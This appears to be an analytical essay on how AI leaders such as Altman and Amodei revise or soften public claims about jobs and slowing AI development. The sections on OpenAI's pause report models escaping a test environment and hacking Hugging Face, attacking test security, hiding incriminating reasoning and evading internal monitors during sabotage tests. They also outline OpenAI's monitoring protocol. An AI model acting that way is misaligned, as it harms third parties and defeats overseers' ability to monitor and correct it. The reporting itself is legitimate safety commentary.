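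The same month, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. The suits concern everyday harms more than catastrophic ones, so OpenAI's frameworks are largely irrelevant. The overall impression the company gave families matters more, since few of them will have read a framework.

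The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may make the documents easier to check. Companies signed these voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

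An outside auditor could see evidence that was missing from the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, such as how widely a company used a model internally and which safeguards were running. None of these steps deals with what leaders say in interviews. But if an auditor finds that a framework leaves a decision to the chief executive, it would be reasonable to ask her whether she still stands by her public statements about how she would make it.

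## Tell an open change of mind from a disavowal

A leader who openly changes her mind and one who disowns a remark can both say "that isn't my view", but only the first accepts that she meant what she said. By retracting the old view, she leaves it on her record, so people can still count it against her judgment.

To revise a statement honestly, a leader has to name it, say that it no longer holds, and give a reason others can check. The invented chief executive might say, "In March I told a podcast that we would shut down any model that failed its bioweapons test. We've dropped that plan, because in June we found a way to remove the dangerous knowledge from a finished model." Her critics may think this is a terrible decision, but they know which statement she has withdrawn and can ask to see the June results. If she had said only that her company's approach to safety "continues to evolve",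 they would not know what had changed or what evidence to ask for.

A good reason is enough to justify dropping a forecast, but someone who took a job because of the podcast remark still has a complaint, no matter how good the June results are.

### Altman on entry-level jobs

On 26 May 2026 Sam Altman spoke by video link to Matt Comyn, the chief executive of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, at a conference in Sydney. Altman said OpenAI's predictions had been "roughly right" on technology and "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications", according to Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026). For example, he had expected "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated by now" and was "delighted to be wrong about this", as Reuters reported in *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026).

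He said plainly that he had been wrong and that his intuitions were "just off". But he didn't repeat any figure or date from his old warnings, so a listener can tell the direction of his error but not its size.

One of his two reasons was that the job losses had not happened, which anyone can check. He cited no numbers, but Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no notable change in occupational unemployment rates, although technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people by May. However, Reuters pointed out that HSBC, Amazon and Commonwealth Bank itself had announced that AI was replacing some of their jobs.

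His other reason was that he had let an AI system answer his Slack messages and emails, introducing itself as "Sam's AI", and had gone back to answering some of them himself because people care about dealing with a person. This experience may well be why he changed his mind, but it is weak evidence about junior staff. People who write to a chief executive usually want him to answer, while people waiting for a spreadsheet from a junior employee may not care who made it.

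Altman also kept part of the warning. He retracted the timing of his forecast but said that he had seen a real risk at the time and that "it still may" happen. Later in the conversation he went further and said he didn't expect the "jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies predict. That is a new forecast, and three and a half years of job figures since the launch of ChatGPT aren't enough to support it. The remark was also a dig at his competitors, one of which had made the best-known forecast of this kind.

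### Amodei's softer version

In 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% (Fortune, 2025). This forecast is much better than Altman's in that it has numbers and a deadline. The deadline is 2030, so nobody could have shown by mid-2026 that the forecast was wrong.

A year later Amodei described AI as a multiplier of workers' output. Business Chief quotes him as saying that if a company automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%, which "kind of expands" to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive.

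That remark is compatible with Amodei's 2025 forecast, though it sounds like the opposite. Suppose 100 people each produce one report a day, and AI makes each of them ten times as productive. The company still needs all 100 people if customers want 1,000 reports a day, but only 50 if they want 500. Amodei described how jobs might survive automation but didn't say how much demand he expected, so his remark doesn't change the forecast.

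Business Chief nevertheless wrote that both men "now acknowledge their predictions were incorrect". That is true of Altman, but Amodei doesn't acknowledge an error in any of his quoted words. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, wrote more carefully that Amodei had "toned down" his warning. But Ma gave the original forecast as 50% of white-collar jobs, leaving out "entry-level", which makes it sound far more drastic than it was.

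In a long post on X in August, Amodei denied being overly negative, pointed to essays in which he gave equal space to AI's benefits, and said that social media clips often made him sound gloomier than he was. The essays are evidence about his overall message, but they don't help much with the jobs forecast. A clip can drop the word "could" or the five-year timeframe, but the figures were his own. He could have made his current view clear by saying either "I still think half of these jobs could go by 2030" or "I no longer think so".

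Altman revised his view more openly than Amodei did, although Amodei's forecast had been more precise. Neither disavowed his earlier remarks. Amodei changed his emphasis, and readers should keep holding him to the 2025 numbers until he withdraws them.

### The suspicion about share listings

Both companies were preparing to go public, and many people suspect that this explains the softer tone. Business Chief attributes this idea to unnamed analysts, who say that talk of mass unemployment puts off pension funds and attracts regulators. Ma also links the change to the planned listings. The timing fits, since Altman spoke in Sydney when, according to Reuters, OpenAI was weeks away from confidentially filing for a listing that could value it at $1 trillion.

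The suspicion is reasonable, since both men had a motive and softened their message at around the same time. But a motive doesn't show that a revision is insincere when the evidence also supports it, and the employment figures did support Altman's. A leader who cared only about investors could have changed the subject, as Amodei did. Altman instead told an audience that his company had been "pretty wrong" about the economy, which was unlikely to reassure anyone about to buy its shares.

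The two men's later behavior is even harder to explain this way. OpenAI filed in June, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). In August Altman announced that it had paused some training because its models were showing signs of misalignment, and in September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Someone trying to calm investors would not normally make either statement.

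Warnings, like reassurances, may have a commercial motive. Fortune (2026) described the two companies as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers would leave. But if a planned listing explains both reassurance and alarm, it doesn't help predict which a leader will offer next. The leader's reasons are more useful to look at. If entry-level jobs start to disappear and Altman says so, his "it still may" was sincere.

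### Did Altman take back his call to slow down?

Read as headlines, Altman's remarks on the speed of AI development look more like a walk-back. In August and September 2026 he said it was time to slow down, and within a month, in October, he said the world should accept "some bad things".

| When | What Altman said | What he was talking about |
|---|---|---|
| July, on a podcast | "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" | Giving society time to prepare for new capabilities |
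| August, to TIME | "I think it is a good time to slow down" | OpenAI's own training |
| 12 September, on X | "we need to pace the frontier" | The leading companies together |
| October, to Politico | The world should "accept some bad things happening" | How much misuse to tolerate in return for wide access |

The July remark came after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. His reason then was that society wasn't ready. By August he had a different one. Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development* quotes his explanation to TIME that research observations had shown "various degrees of misalignment". Both reasons can be true, but the second is a much more serious admission for a chief executive to make about his own products.

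Altman also presented the August decision as no change. He wrote on X that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He had some grounds for this, since OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already called for a halt at the most dangerous level of cyber capability. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company had never before paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI itself wrote that day that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Altman would have been more candid had he said that events that summer had changed his mind.

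Altman's September post was a reply to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Manton Reece quotes it in a blog post titled *Pacing the Frontier* (also the title of the employees' petition). Altman agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier" and called it "a primary topic of discussions" inside OpenAI in recent weeks. He also said "We will do the same" about Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) rightly centers on this commitment, because outsiders can find out whether the evaluators got their access, whereas "we need to pace" is an opinion with no date or quantity attached.

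The next day Altman added that pacing would have a cost but be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

In October a Politico interviewer asked Altman how his view of AI rules differed from Anthropic's. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the fullest account of his answer. Altman said he would not restrict access to AI even if that guaranteed no major hacks, scams or other misuse, because people would do far more good with it than harm. He wanted the world to accept "bounded risks" and risks "that we understand", but not "the really catastrophic risk".

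The October interview doesn't retract anything he said in September. In September he was discussing how fast companies should build more powerful models, and in October how freely people should be able to use them. Someone can consistently want slower development and wide access, as many people do with new medicines. He also excluded catastrophic risk, which was the main reason for pacing.

The headlines made the conflict look worse. Stanciuc (2026) quotes Altman differently in the headline, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*, than in the article, where Altman says "some bad things happening". "Harm" is a fair paraphrase of "bad things", but it shouldn't be in quotation marks. Stanciuc did report that Altman still backed Amodei's call and drew the line at a serious loss of control.

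Altman said he would not give up open access to prevent "major hacks", among other things, though two months earlier OpenAI had paused training partly because of a major hack. He may have meant that hacks by people are a bounded risk, unlike hacks by a model acting on its own, but this isn't clear from the interview. It is the obvious follow-up question, since a model that breaks into another company unasked has escaped control to some extent, even if the damage is small.

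### What OpenAI paused and released

If Altman's words leave room for doubt, OpenAI's conduct should show how much slowing down he had in mind.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the two-week pause. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. The largest planned run remained on hold after the two weeks. A significant number of other jobs involving Astra also remained on hold until they met stricter security rules.

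OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The pause didn't last long. On 26 August TIME published a second interview, in which Altman said that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum", as ThePrint quotes him. The large training run restarted two days later. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called the most capable model it had broadly deployed. By the time Altman agreed with Amodei that frontier AI development needed pacing, the restarted run had been going for two weeks and Astra had been out for nine days.

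OpenAI then released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra during the autumn, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026). On 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, bringing the total to five models in under eleven weeks. The new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to company figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

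Most people who heard "a good time to slow down" in August would not have expected this. But Altman never said how long the slowdown would last or that OpenAI would release fewer models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by Axios, has argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not delaying for a fixed period. By that definition, a company that pauses, improves its safeguards and then restarts is pacing itself properly, however quickly it does so.

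Whether OpenAI took enough time then depends on its test results, which are mixed. It tempted its models to attack the security systems around a test instead of solving the task. According to OpenAI, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than the older model to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Reading that reasoning was one of the safeguards OpenAI had expanded in August. The company said it took the trend seriously, and it released Astra with extra monitoring.

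"Slow down" is therefore a fairly good description of a few weeks in August, but a rather poor one of the autumn. Altman didn't walk the remark back, but OpenAI's releases soon left it with little practical meaning. To tell whether the company is still slowing down, a reader can check what it is holding back now and for how long. On 1 September, it was holding back "some smaller experimental training runs".

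Self-interest could also explain his support for joint pacing, since a company that is behind gains when everyone slows down. He admitted to TIME that OpenAI had fallen behind in research, and by August Anthropic had overtaken it in annualized revenue. But OpenAI paused its own training first, without any agreement that others would do the same, which could only put it further behind.

### How audiences judge leaders who back down

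Leaders often avoid admitting a change of mind because they expect people to punish them for it. Political scientists have tested whether people do, mostly with presidents and military threats.

The standard experiment is in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), by the political scientist Michael Tomz. He gave 1,127 American adults a story in which one country invades another. Some read that the US president said he would stay out and did so, while others read that he threatened to send troops and then didn't. In both versions, the invasion succeeds and American troops stay at home. About 33% disapproved of the president who had said he would stay out, compared with 49% for the one who backed down, a difference of 16 percentage points. The difference was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

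The president in Tomz's experiment gave no excuse for backing down. In another survey experiment, *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had the president in some versions explain that new information had changed his assessment. He lost much less approval than a president who simply backed down, and his party made little difference. Respondents had no way to check whether the new information was any good, so a leader has a selfish motive to offer such an explanation whether or not there was a real reason to change course.

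Later work suggests that the original experiment exaggerates how much people care about consistency. In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger added a scenario in which the president makes the threat and carries it out. Comparing this president with the one who stays out shows how many people object to the threat itself. They found that some respondents were punishing the president who backed down for threatening war at all, and would have disapproved even if he had kept his word.

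The closest paper to the AI cases, *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (2017) by Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt, covers business leaders as well as politicians. In 15 studies with 5,552 participants, people read about a leader who took a position for moral or practical reasons and later changed it. They thought leaders who had taken a moral stand were more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had given practical reasons, even when they agreed with the new position. Two excuses, a life-changing experience and outside circumstances, made the leaders who had dropped a moral stand look somewhat braver but no less hypocritical.

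This may explain some of the evasiveness in the AI industry. Its leaders often present safety as a moral duty, and these results suggest that doing so makes a later change of mind more damaging to them. Altman's jobs forecast was a practical prediction, and most people were glad it was wrong, so he could retract it with little damage. A leader who has promised to stop building a dangerous model can't expect the same reception.

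These findings may not fully apply outside foreign policy. A broken threat may damage a whole country's reputation, which seems to be part of what Tomz's respondents minded, while a chief executive's reversal mostly damages her own company's. The people who can punish her are customers, investors, employees and regulators rather than voters, and a customer who disapproves may still keep the subscription. The experiments also showed every participant both statements, but few people saw both Amodei's forecast and his later remark. Leaders who say nothing about a change may therefore avoid any penalty.

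### Trackers of leaders' statements

Some organizations try to close that gap by comparing leaders' statements with later conduct. For example, ControlAI, a campaign group that wants much tighter limits on advanced AI, describes its page *Artificial Guarantees* as a collection of inconsistent statements, shifting positions and broken promises. Each entry has two lines, "What They Say" and "What They Do". An early version, from when OpenAI was reportedly worth $80 billion, includes these pairs.

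| What they say, according to ControlAI | What they do | How well the pair works |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: OpenAI sees the need for AI regulation | Lobby the EU to reduce it | Well. The documents TIME obtained support it |
| Amodei: governments should create testing and auditing regimes | Lobby against testing and auditing proposed in California | Fairly well, though someone can want audits and oppose one version of them |
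| Amodei: Anthropic will not work to advance the state of the art | Release Claude 3.5 Sonnet as better than competitors' models | Badly. It turns a disputed intention into a flat promise |
| Altman: AI going wrong could mean "lights out for all of us" | Say that AGI will "change the world much less than we think" | Badly. One is a worst case and the other an expectation |

ControlAI's page is useful for the first two pairs because it puts a leader's public remarks and the company's lobbying in one place. A reader who hears a leader ask for regulation in an interview is unlikely to look up what the company's lobbyists were doing that month. No walk-back would reveal the conflict either, because a company that lobbies quietly against its leader's public position has no reason to issue a statement about it.

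The third pair leaves out most of the dispute over what Anthropic promised. "Will not work to" is also much firmer than "do not wish to", the wording of the company's 2023 essay.

The last pair has a different fault. Altman's second line is another statement, not something he did. ControlAI says that he is "now promising" that AGI will change the world less than expected, but this is a forecast. He may have changed his mind, or he may believe both statements, since a person can expect a new technology to go fairly well and still think that the worst outcome would be the end of everything. ControlAI also lists this pair twice, which makes his record look longer than it is.

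Other collections have similar problems. Frontier Voices' *What the people building frontier AI actually said* lets readers filter leaders' statements by person, topic and date, which helps them find the original wording. But one of its introductions states that Anthropic dropped its "founding pledge" never to train a model without safety guarantees. That commitment came from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in 2023, two years after the company was founded.

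A column can handle the same material better because it has room to describe the circumstances. In April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* compared this request with his 2015 claim that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and with OpenAI's lobbying against safety bills. Platformer's writer, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, didn't call this a broken promise. He acknowledged that Altman was writing after a traumatic event and had called the public's fear justified. He objected that the appeal for calm sounded hollow from someone who had spent ten years raising the alarm. That criticism would be fair even if a leader had kept every promise he made.

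Trackers could avoid most of these mistakes by recording a little more about each statement:

- the exact words, with the date, the source and any "if" or "could"
- whether it was a forecast, an opinion, an intention or a commitment
- whether the later entry is conduct or just another statement
- whether the speaker acknowledged the change and gave a reason

The last item matters most for leaders' incentives. A two-line format would show Altman's remarks on jobs as a warning followed by a reversal, with his own admission as the evidence against him. Amodei would be harder to list because he never said his forecast was wrong. A tracker that records who owned up to a change would give leaders at least some reason to admit one.
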